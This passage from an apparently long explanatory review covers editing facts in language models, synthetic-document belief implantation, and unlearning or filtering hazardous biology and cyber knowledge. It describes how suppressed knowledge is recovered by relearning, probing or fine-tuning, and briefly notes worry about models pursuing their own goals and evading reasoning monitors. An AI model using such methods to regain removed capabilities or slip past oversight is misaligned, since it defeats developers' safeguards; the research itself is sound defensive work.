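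To separate failures of editing from gaps in knowledge, Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only related facts that the model had known beforehand. ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to produce the edits, still averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy. They scored at least 86.8% when a question used another name for the subject, but did much worse on the logical consequences of an edit, especially for famous subjects. With ROME on the model GPT-J, accuracy on these consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues think this is because more facts depend on a popular subject, which suggests that updating a model after a change of head of government may be especially hard.

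The edits also damaged facts they should have left unchanged. On GPT-2, ROME preserved only 37.6% of the tested facts about the edited subject that didn't depend on the edit, as one might expect if those facts share a key. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA and found that the model gave the old answer in only about a fifth of them. In the rest, it declined to answer or produced something wrong or irrelevant, so the edit had usually disturbed the related fact without updating it.

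### The gap between reported and realistic success

Even success on the direct question depends heavily on how researchers score it. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets that a model had answered wrongly. They made each edit separately, starting from the original model. After editing, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 38.5% of the questions correctly, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

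Yang and colleagues traced the gap to four features of those tests. The table shows the results on Llama-3-8B as they changed one feature after another. WISE, the last method, stores edits in an added memory.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| Model has to build on its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
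| Another model judges whether the answer is correct | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| Model has to stop by itself | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

In the usual test, the evaluator feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks each prediction. If the correct answer is "Andy Burnham", a model that started with "Keir" would then receive "Andy" and need only add "Burnham". Scoring by matching tokens would also give partial credit for "Andy Starmer". The test cuts the model's answer off at the length of the correct one, so it misses anything that follows. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it. Another correctly began an answer with "April 1st" but then said that the day ended at noon on April 2nd.

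Cutting off the answer hid the most errors. Llama-3-8B has no chat training and might ramble even without an edit, but that can't explain all the errors, since ROME reached only 58.5% in the realistic test on Llama-2-7b-chat, which does have chat training.

### Thousands of edits in a row

Keeping a model up to date requires repeated edits, and each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have changed. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that models edited with ROME and MEMIT slowly lose earlier edits and other facts, then suddenly collapse. Models edited with ROME forgot almost three times as many earlier edits as those edited with MEMIT. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, 1,000 edits made one at a time reduced average success to about 10%. A simple form of fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%, but largely destroyed the models' answers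 to unrelated questions.

Editors in 2026 last much longer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, explain the collapse by how far the weights can drift. If an editor ignores its earlier edits, the upper limit on the size of the edited matrix grows in proportion to the number of edits. If it tries to protect them, the limit grows with the logarithm of that number. The limit stays constant if the editor produces the same weights as one large batch would. For a single layer, their method does this by keeping two running sums:

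$$\Delta_t=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(C+\sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $r_i$ is the correction for edit $i$, measured from the original weights, and $t$ is the number of edits so far. If new and old facts have equal weight, this is MEMIT's formula with the sums written out. Each new fact adds one term to each sum, much as the naive Bayes spam filter could add a message to its counts or subtract one.

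Facts that keep changing are also difficult to update with this formula. When Burnham leaves office, the developer will need to store his successor's name as a different value for almost the same key. Unless the developer first subtracted the Burnham edit, the sums would contain both values and the result would lie about halfway between them.

With this method, Liu and colleagues edited Qwen3-8B 10,000 times, one fact at a time, on CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts. Afterward, the model gave the new answer 91.3% of the time, and its score on MMLU, the broad academic exam, was only two points lower than after 1,000 edits. But it gave the new answer to only 49.0% of reworded questions and kept its original answer on 8.8% of unrelated prompts. Both figures were already poor after 1,000 edits, at 54.4% and 11.3%, so stability over many edits did not solve the older problems.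 On another benchmark, ZsRE, the success rate on reworded questions was much higher, at 84.5% after 10,000 edits. Liu and colleagues measured success by whether the target was the most probable output, so their figures aren't comparable with those from Yang and colleagues' realistic tests.

Other recent methods control the drift in different ways:

- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, protect the directions in which the original weight matrices act most strongly, and tested this with up to 20,000 edits.
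- *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that a normalisation step lets two editors, UltraEdit and RLEdit, run for 20,000 edits, and that performance collapses immediately without it.
- Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, edit only a sparse set of internal features, and report that models keep their general knowledge and mathematics scores after 3,000 edits.
- *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) repeats earlier edits during training and steers new ones away from them. It reports better answers to questions beyond the edited wording with about 5,000 edits.

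A harder test can still expose problems after far fewer edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measures whether edited models use new facts while following instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's own method scored 67.3% overall after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40. The method wasn't designed for long sequences of edits, but a developer should ask how an editor was scored before relying on a claim that it can handle 20,000.

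### Training on synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning starts from text, as ordinary training does. The developer has a language model write thousands of documents in which the new fact is true, then trains the target model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply this implants a fact. The study came from Anthropic's Fellows Program and several other institutions, and used this procedure:

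1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, with background and likely consequences.
2. Have a language model propose types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for each type, then full texts. It then criticises and revises them.
3. Put a marker at the start of each document and mix in an equal amount of ordinary web text. Without these precautions, the trained model brings up the new fact in unrelated conversations.
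4. Fine-tune the model on the mixture. The main experiments used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web texts for each fact.

The researchers used false facts so that they could tell the implanted knowledge from what the model already knew. For example, they taught Llama 3.3 70B that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. These tasks all depend on the baking temperature without being direct questions about it. To test how firmly the model held the fact, they told it that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that contained the fact, or had another model argue against the fact for four turns.

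Facts implanted with synthetic documents usually passed both kinds of test. AlphaEdit, a later method in the same family as ROME and MEMIT, did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest. A persuasive prompt worked well in practical tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning didn't undo the effect of synthetic documents, although the test covered only up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning.

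Implanting a fact failed mostly when it contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text about it. Linear probes trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements detected most of the implausible falsehoods. They missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training and three of the five dated before it.

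A change of prime minister is a plausible event, so these results are encouraging. But the invented recent events were so plausible that the original model often agreed with them before any training, so its agreement afterwards is weak evidence that the training worked. Even after fine-tuning, the model declined to answer about 20% of the open questions about such events because the events fell after its knowledge cutoff.

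Slocum and colleagues also didn't test whether the model still knows when a replaced fact was true. Their training made the model represent the original fact as false, but "Starmer was prime minister in 2025" would still be true after a successor took office. The documents for an update should therefore state when each person held the office, and some should be set before the change. Writing tens of thousands of documents and training on them also takes far more work than editing one matrix.

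### Looking the fact up instead

With retrieval, the system looks up the fact when a user asks a question. It searches a document index or the web and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. To record a change of prime minister, the operator adds an entry for the new one with a start date and puts an end date on the old entry, and can make later corrections just as easily.

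This approach has done well against direct editing. Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that", and on LLaMA this scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME across their ripple tests. It did less well on some logical consequences, where GPT-3 often declined to answer. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) compared methods on many real factual updates and found that retrieval "vastly outperforms" specialised editing, though it takes more computation per answer. The comparison covered ROME, MEMIT and WISE, but not the newer editors that still work after thousands of changes.

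Retrieval fails if the system doesn't search. Someone who asks for a draft letter inviting the prime minister to open a school hasn't asked who the prime minister is, so the model may not look it up and may address the letter to Starmer. The model may also retrieve the right page and still give the outdated answer it learned in training. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) deals with this by choosing which retrieved facts to use and making the outdated answer less likely.

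It is also easier to argue a model out of a fact in the prompt than one in its weights, as Slocum and colleagues found. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trains models to treat facts in a marked part of the prompt as true. This works better than ordinary prompting, but under repeated challenge the models still abandon these facts more readily than models trained on synthetic documents about a single fact. Both studies used false facts, which are easier to argue against than a dated news report.

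Changing the weights is still worthwhile when the model has to work offline, or when it will use the fact in so many tasks that searching each time would be slow or unreliable. It also makes sense for an open-weight model, because the developer can't be sure users will connect it to a current index. If the developer is about to train a new version, adding recent documents to the training data is better than making a long series of small edits.

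For most chatbots, the best realistic option is to use retrieval now and train a new version later. With retrieval, the chatbot would look up the office-holder, name Burnham for today and Starmer for 2025, and get the simpler consequences right. It would still make occasional mistakes in tasks that don't trigger a search, until a new version had learned the change from text with dates attached. In the meantime, a direct edit can correct a few isolated facts if the developer tests full answers, related facts and questions about the past. None of these studies tested all five conditions together, so a high score for giving the new answer does not by itself show that an update has worked.

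## Removing a dangerous capability from a trained model

A request to remove a dangerous capability rarely specifies what the model should answer instead or which questions would test the change, whereas a developer who updates a fact can write down both. For example, "Remove the model's ability to help with biological weapons" could mean deleting a list of hazardous facts, all knowledge of virology, or the skill of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work.

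### Facts, fields and skills

A hazardous fact is a single piece of information, such as one step in making a particular poison. A developer can write such facts as questions with short answers, train the model to unlearn them, and test the result as they would for private facts. A relearning test, which retrains the model on some of the unlearned facts and checks whether the others return, works well if knowing some of the facts doesn't help in guessing the rest.

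There is no complete list of the facts in a field, so developers define the field with documents. The WMDP benchmark uses biology papers and security documents. This limits the choice of unlearning method. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* could not test several methods on WMDP because they need questions with answers, and the benchmark's forget set is plain text.

A skill is the ability to do something new, such as finding the flaw in a program that nobody has examined before, so no set of documents contains it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* says that capabilities result from many pieces of knowledge working together, perhaps from different fields, and are therefore spread more widely through a model's weights than single facts. To test whether a skill has been removed, an evaluator has to compare how quickly the unlearned model and a model that was never taught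 the skill learn it. Training the unlearned model on some examples and testing it on others isn't enough, because practice on some examples improves performance on others even in a model that never had the skill.

### The dual-use argument

The main argument against removing capabilities has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A harmful task requires certain knowledge.
2. A beneficial task requires the same knowledge.
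3. Removing that knowledge therefore makes the model worse at both tasks.

This is valid, but people often draw a stronger conclusion, that nothing can stop the harmful task without spoiling the beneficial one. That needs a stronger premise. Let $H$ be everything the harmful task requires and $B$ everything the beneficial tasks require. The stronger conclusion follows only if

$$H\subseteq B$$

which means that the harmful task requires nothing beyond what the beneficial tasks require. A large overlap is not enough. If $H$ contains even one essential item outside $B$, a developer could remove that item and leave the beneficial tasks alone. The removal would still fail if the user could supply the item or the model could work it out from $B$.

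How much usefulness a model loses also depends on who uses it. Even if virology is equally necessary for vaccines and weapons, a travel company's chatbot can lose all of it without becoming less useful to its customers.

Secure coding is the hardest case for unlearning. A programmer writing a safe login page and an attacker trying to break into it both have to know that someone can type a database command into the username box. The attacker also has to find a flaw in a particular system, but so does a defender checking that system, and both use the same skill. *Open Problems* adds that a model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them, so unlearning could make its ordinary code less safe.

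In medicine, whether a dangerous capability can be removed without losing a useful one depends on the harm. A doctor has to know which dose of a drug is lethal to prescribe a safe one, so removing that knowledge from a model to prevent deliberate overdoses would also damage its ability to prescribe. But a hospital's assistant can diagnose and treat patients without knowing how to make a virus spread more easily. A vaccine laboratory might need that knowledge. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) points out that modelling vaccine candidates has much in common with making a virus more transmissible.

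Some knowledge of toxic chemistry can also be removed without removing the useful chemistry around it. The reactions that produce poisons can also produce medicines, so hardly anyone would accept a model without organic chemistry, but few legitimate users need a complete recipe for a nerve agent. But *Open Problems* warns that a model that has lost one synthesis route could rebuild it from the chemistry it kept, or find another that is harder to detect. The paper presents this as a possibility and reports no experiment, but the risk must grow as models get better at chemistry.

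### The case for removing information anyway

Roger (2024), who helped to develop the relearning test with split facts, accepts part of the dual-use argument in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. He names two kinds of ability that he thinks developers can't remove robustly. One is using permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose. If a model has to help students with hacking competitions, removing information won't stop it from helping criminals. The other is rediscovering missing information or learning it from the prompt, which he expects models to do better as they become more powerful.

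He argues that removal is still worthwhile where rediscovery is hard. His first example, virology, is plausible because much of the field consists of experimental results that nobody could reach by reasoning alone. He would also remove facts about a model's own situation, such as who runs the company that built it, because he worries about models that pursue their own goals as well as about criminals. A model could probably rediscover known types of software flaw if it had enough time to reason, but an operator who monitors its written reasoning might notice.

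Roger would leave such information in models used for security work. This partly answers the dual-use argument, because not every user needs the same model, even though harmful and beneficial uses may need the same knowledge. The operator would then have to decide who gets which version, and Roger concedes that it is very hard to tell whether a user's intentions are legitimate.

Roger also argues that many skills rest on removable information. Writing a Python program requires knowledge of Python's syntax, and writing a function that calls itself requires familiarity with certain patterns, so a developer could remove both in the same way as facts. He limited this claim to the models of 2024, which he thought could not reinvent such patterns from scratch. Models that reason at length before answering have made that assumption less safe. The approach also helps only if the harmful skill depends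 on some information that the useful skills don't. Removing Python's syntax, for example, would stop a model from writing any Python, including harmless programs.

One method Roger suggests is to add false facts instead of deleting true ones. If 90% of the software flaws a model knew about were invented, an attack that relied on its knowledge would usually fail and might expose the attacker. Deeb and Roger tested the simplest version, and it did not work. Roger also notes that innocent users could receive the false information, and that people could compile lists of the falsehoods to get round them.

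Others argue more modestly that unlearning can lower the risk without eliminating it. Suppose a plot has five steps, and the plotters have an 80% chance of completing each one with a model's help. If the steps are independent, their chance of completing all five is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. If unlearning halves their chance at one step, their overall chance falls to about 16%. It hardly falls if they can find the missing knowledge in a library or get it from another model.

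*Open Problems* disagrees with these replies less than it seems to. It argues that unlearning can't be a complete solution for controlling capabilities, and neither Roger nor the more modest case claims that it can. The replies don't address its practical objection that developers keep discovering new ways for a harmful ability to show itself, so they have to revise the target and unlearn again, each time starting from a model that earlier rounds have damaged. The main disagreement is about how easily models rebuild what they have lost. *Open Problems* treats this as a basic limit, while Roger expects a critical period in which models are already dangerous but can't yet easily rediscover much of the missing information. Nobody has measured how long such a period would last, and it would probably end sooner for software flaws than for virology.

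### What a low WMDP score seemed to show

The first results on WMDP suggested that a developer could remove a model's knowledge of a hazardous field with little loss of general knowledge. When Li and colleagues applied the unlearning method CUT to Zephyr-7B in 2024, its biology score fell almost to the level of guessing, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed. Measured in points above guessing, the model kept 11% of its biology score and 96% of its MMLU score.

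Researchers used scores like these to verify that hazardous knowledge was gone. But others later found much of that knowledge in other unlearned models, either by training them on school mathematics or, in Shone and Dunlap's case, by testing answer probabilities. A low score is therefore evidence only of how a model answers. *Open Problems* cites a finding that much of RMU's effect comes from random noise that appears inside the network when the text looks harmful, not from loss of knowledge.

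The small drop on MMLU is therefore weak evidence about the dual-use argument. Hiding a model's knowledge of a field can reduce its general performance much less than removing that knowledge, so a small drop may only mean that the method hid it.

### Why hiding costs less than removing

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows how this can happen in a network small enough to analyse in full. The network compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, so several features have to share space. In the clearest case, features A and B push the four numbers in exactly opposite directions. When the researchers deleted B's direction, they also deleted A's, and the average error in reconstructing A more than doubled. When they trained the network to silence B's output instead, the error for A did not change.

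If the two directions only partly coincide, a developer can separate them, but at a price. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 or −1 for directions on the same line. Any linear edit that preserves A exactly and removes B must stretch some internal states by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

The factor is 1.2 when $\rho=0.5$, 2.3 when $\rho=0.9$ and 7.1 when $\rho=0.99$. When $\rho$ is 1 or −1, no such edit exists. This is a geometric version of the dual-use argument: the more a capability shares with another, the harder it is to remove.

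Samanta and colleagues then checked whether the silenced feature was gone. They measured the chance that an input containing B produced a higher output for B than an input without it, counting ties as half. After suppression this chance was 0.505, about the same as guessing. Restoring a single number, the output's bias, to its earlier value raised the chance to 0.815. B's signal had to survive in this experiment because the researchers had kept the first half of the network fixed. When they let that half change too, restoring the bias no longer worked and a linear probe found almost nothing. A more flexible probe still detected B, scoring 0.722, compared with 0.931 before unlearning. The researchers don't claim that language models behave the same way.

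### Entanglement in language models

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested in small language models whether shared structure causes collateral damage. Earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning method, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the model itself. This study kept both fixed and varied the model.

The researchers trained six models of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. For five of them, they used Selective Gradient Masking, which separates biology from other subjects by reserving a small part of each layer for it. Training on biology articles changed only that part. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched that part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. They used the method for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a model's training, or for all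 of it. They then applied to all six models three unlearning methods that used no information about how each model was trained.

When the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, the damage to unrelated subjects from RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the ordinary one. With the third method, which moves all the weights away from their original values, the damage was only 1.3 times smaller in the most separated models, and the margins of error overlapped.

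The models are tiny by current standards, and the special training may have changed them in other ways too. The experiment also separated biology from subjects such as history, but did not separate dangerous biology from useful biology. Performance fell more in medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology, than in distant ones, and with RMU it wasn't clear that separation protected these close subjects. Still, the result matters for the dual-use argument because it shows that the damage from removing a capability depends partly on how the developer trained the model, not only on what the dangerous and useful uses have in common.

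*PreUnlearn* (Su, 2026) finds a similar pattern of damage, which is strongest near the forget set and weaker for more distant subjects, but still extends into other fields. It also finds that comparing the forget set with the test questions helps predict the damage before unlearning begins, so a developer could reject a risky forget set without damaging a model first.

Ronchetti tries to protect neighbouring knowledge directly. The method pairs hazardous requests with harmless ones on the same subject, such as writing an attack and checking a security patch. It records the activations that the harmless requests produce and finds the main directions they occupy, which form the columns of a matrix $V$. It then multiplies every change to a layer's weights by

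$$P=I-VV^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. For an activation $h$ that lies entirely in the protected directions, $Ph=0$, so the change can't affect it. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, protecting 95% of the variation in harmless activations took up only 8% of the available dimensions on average, which left plenty of room for unlearning.

Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with the hazardous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, while Gemma-3-4B's fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. Both kept 100% accuracy on the matched harmless requests, so a developer can sometimes change how a model handles dangerous requests without spoiling its answers to very similar safe ones. But a model can comply less often and still retain the knowledge. A second version of the method, which edits the weights in one step, lowered Gemma's WMDP cybersecurity score by only two percentage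 points. In another test, putting an example of legitimate science before a hazardous request raised the unlearned Qwen model's compliance from 1.5% to 15.8%, so it evidently retained some of the ability.

### Distilling the unlearned model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, propose a way to leave hidden knowledge behind. In their first experiment, they trained one model of 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second, the "oracle", on English alone. The oracle was the best possible target for unlearning Korean because it had never been trained on it. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs almost matched.

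The bilingual model had now unlearned Korean as well as any method could, judging by its outputs. But when Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the other. They got the same result with arithmetic, where one model had learned all four operations and the oracle had learned only addition and subtraction. So even a perfect match with a retrained model's outputs doesn't show that the knowledge has been removed from the weights.

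They also trained a model with random starting weights to reproduce the oracle's outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Both models trained to match the oracle had the same target, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean came from their starting weights.

Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and the two models are the student and the teacher. For each text $x$, the student's training reduces the quantity

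$$\sum_y p_T(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_T(y\mid x)}{p_S(y\mid x)}$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to each possible next token $y$. The teacher's weights don't appear in this formula. If the teacher hides its Korean so well that its probabilities carry no trace of the language, a student with random weights has no way to learn it. A student that starts as a copy of the bilingual model already has the Korean, and it can match the teacher's outputs without losing it.

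Developers have no oracle in practice, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. They tried gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and MaxEnt, which makes all next tokens about equally likely on the text to be forgotten. Each student resisted relearning better than its teacher did, and some came close to a model trained on perfectly filtered data. RMU gave a weaker result in arithmetic, where the teacher still answered 6.8% of the forbidden problems correctly and only 62% of the permitted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for MaxEnt. Poor unlearning in the teacher leads to poor distillation, because the student can learn whatever remains in the teacher's outputs.

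### What distillation costs

Training a student from random weights costs a great deal, because it has to learn everything else again too. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model only partly and then repairs it:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $N$ is random noise, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. With $\alpha=0$ the weights are unchanged, and with $\alpha=1$ nothing of the old weights remains. The damaged copy, called the student, is then trained with the undamaged unlearned model as its teacher until the student regains 95% of its performance on the retained tasks or has gone through the whole training set once.

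Damaging the model more makes it more resistant to relearning, but the damage takes longer to repair. Even $\alpha=0.2$ helped noticeably for Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. If retraining would cost $10 million, UNDO would cost $6 million to $8 million, a far smaller saving than unlearning was originally expected to offer. UNDO saves much more on labelling, since it needs labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it. Many developers also already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and they could apply unlearning to the large model first at little extra cost.

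The results on WMDP were less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with $\alpha=0.25$ and tried seven kinds of relearning attack. The model relearned more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think they repaired the model too little, since they distilled it on only 0.015% as much text as it was originally trained on. They expect developers with more resources to do better, but this remains untested.

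Korean and multiplication are also unusually easy to remove. A model can write fluent English without revealing any Korean grammar, but it can't discuss vaccines well without revealing a good deal about viruses. In distillation, the student will learn any virology that the teacher uses in its outputs. The developer still has to decide how much virology to suppress in the teacher, and so still faces the dual-use problem.

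### A model served through an interface

If people can reach a model only through the company's own service, suppressing a capability can achieve most of what removing it would. The company can add a filter, close suspicious accounts and respond to new jailbreaks. In the best realistic case, most users, including many who try jailbreaks, don't get the listed hazardous facts, and the model remains nearly as good at medicine and chemistry as before. The company could also offer a fuller version to a vaccine laboratory whose identity it has checked.

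A developer can't expect to remove a skill that attackers and defenders share, or to stop the model from applying ordinary knowledge to material that a user pastes into the prompt. The developer can honestly claim that the service makes certain information harder to get, but not that the model is incapable of causing harm.

This changes if the company lets customers fine-tune the model, because they can undo the suppression. Checking their training data for hazardous material is not enough, as the mathematics problems showed. The company would have to keep its filter in front of every customised version and retest each one for the suppressed knowledge.

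### An open-weight model

Once a company publishes a model's weights, suppression stops only people who are unwilling or unable to train the model.

For a list of facts, the best realistic outcome is that an attacker could recover them only by supplying them. Unlearning the facts and then distilling the model into fresh weights could achieve this if the facts can't be inferred from what the model still knows. This would be real protection, because an attacker who already has the facts doesn't need the model.

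An attacker can collect published papers in a field such as virology and train the model on them. At best, unlearning can make this take as much data and computation as teaching the field to a model that never learned it. No method can do better, because even the English-only oracle could learn Korean. The developer would also have to accept somewhat worse performance in neighbouring subjects.

Unlearning offers no good outcome when harmful and beneficial uses depend on exactly the same skill, such as finding flaws in software. The developer has to release a model that has the skill, release one that is worse at both attack and defence, or keep the weights private.

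Distillation has come close to matching a retrained model only in small models with cleanly separated subjects. A developer relying on it for a large open-weight model should check before release that the unlearned model relearns the capability no faster than a comparable model trained on filtered data learns it.

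## Keeping dangerous knowledge out, or in a removable part, during training

Post-training unlearning starts from weights that already contain the dangerous knowledge, and may leave it there even when the outputs look right, as in Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment. A developer can avoid this problem by acting during the first training. One way is to filter the training data, which leaves no hidden virology for an attacker to recover, provided the filter catches all of it. Another is to let the model train on the dangerous text but confine most of what it learns from that text to a small set of weights that the developer can delete.

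Both approaches limit in advance what each text can influence, as sharded training does for records. But neither comes with a proof that it worked, because nobody has a complete list of the texts a model could learn virology from.

### A filter in two stages

*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on language models with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted to keep out the knowledge that the WMDP biology questions test. Their pipeline had two stages:

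1. Search for keywords. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, listed key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. A program then searched all the training data for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them.
2. Classify the rest. A much smaller model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain hazardous material. The pipeline left out documents above a set threshold.

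The keyword search cleared about 92% of the documents, so only about 8% had to go through the slower classifier. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the keyword search had flagged. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training run and 9.4% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. A weaker filter used the classifier in the final stage only and dropped 5.0% of the documents there. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

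Every model was trained on 550 billion tokens, whether or not its data was filtered. Reaching that total with filtered data required repeating a little of the remaining text.

### What the filtered models knew

WMDP scores can exaggerate a model's knowledge, because choosing the longest option on every biology question gives 46% accuracy. The researchers therefore removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the options never appear together, and a program compares the probability the model gives to each answer.

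On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the activations on harmful text. Someone who tested the models only by asking questions would have had little reason to prefer filtering.

The researchers measured general ability with MMLU, leaving out its biology topics, and tested high-school and college biology separately. Three other tests covered everyday physical reasoning, predicting the last word of a passage and choosing a plausible continuation. They observed no loss of unrelated abilities. However, they trained the models only until the unfiltered one reached about 50% on the WMDP biology questions, so the tests could not detect damage to skills that none of the models had.

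Further training revealed a much clearer difference between the methods. The researchers trained each model on WMDP's biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as those with post-training safeguards. Harmless training on encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, much as training on mathematics problems had undone RMU, but it didn't change the filtered models' biology scores.

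Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a training run of 10,000 steps costs only about $50 in computing time, which they consider enough to reverse the filter. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to train a language model. Collecting the right text is therefore probably a greater obstacle than paying for the computation.

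*Deep Ignorance* also tested adding false biology documents to the training data, much as Roger had suggested adding false facts. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false documents familiarised the models with biological concepts, which helped them find shortcuts in the tests.

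### Filtering in released models

In August 2025, Anthropic published its own experiment in removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. Maiwald and colleagues cite it as evidence that filtering can weaken a model in the chosen field while leaving its other abilities largely intact. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* nevertheless calls filtering "a blunt instrument", because each training run produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities.

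OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering in public documents by the end of 2025. But *Deep Ignorance* reviewed such statements in August 2025 and found that no developer had given precise details of what it removed, how, how much, or how it checked the result. A system card's statement that the developer filtered harmful content is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a particular capability.

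Developers of biology models have been more specific. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins.

### Adding suppression to filtering

Further training can undo filtering much sooner than the *Deep Ignorance* results suggest. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to 1.03 billion weights on educational web pages after removing the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the text. They then trained the models on medical papers. The largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

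This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the subject, model size and measure all differ. A model can probably get better at predicting medical prose quickly by picking up the vocabulary and style, whereas answering a question about a particular virus requires a specific fact. So a claim about how long a filter lasts only makes sense if it specifies the test used.

After every 50 steps of ordinary training, Glarou and Jaggi's method takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the documents that the filter removed. Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but here the ordinary steps in between may repair much of the unintended damage. The table shows how many tokens of further training each model needed to match the unfiltered one.

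| Method | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering whole documents, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering individual medical tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering whole documents, with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

For the larger model, suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 20. The model predicted general text almost as well, but it answered biology questions somewhat worse than with filtering alone. Even so, two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training text. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack, suppression had lost its advantage over token filtering on medical questions by the end.

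### Reserving weights for a subject

Training on any dangerous document that a filter misses can spread the knowledge throughout the model, but a broader filter discards more useful text. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes such misses less damaging. The developer reserves some of the weights for a dangerous subject before training, then controls which weights each text can change. Developers who search a finished model for a fact have to guess where training put it, but gradient routing lets them choose the place in advance.

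Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking (SGTM), the version that Wybitul and colleagues later used. In every layer, it reserves a few units of the feed-forward network and an attention head, a component that passes information between tokens. What happens next depends on the label of the text:

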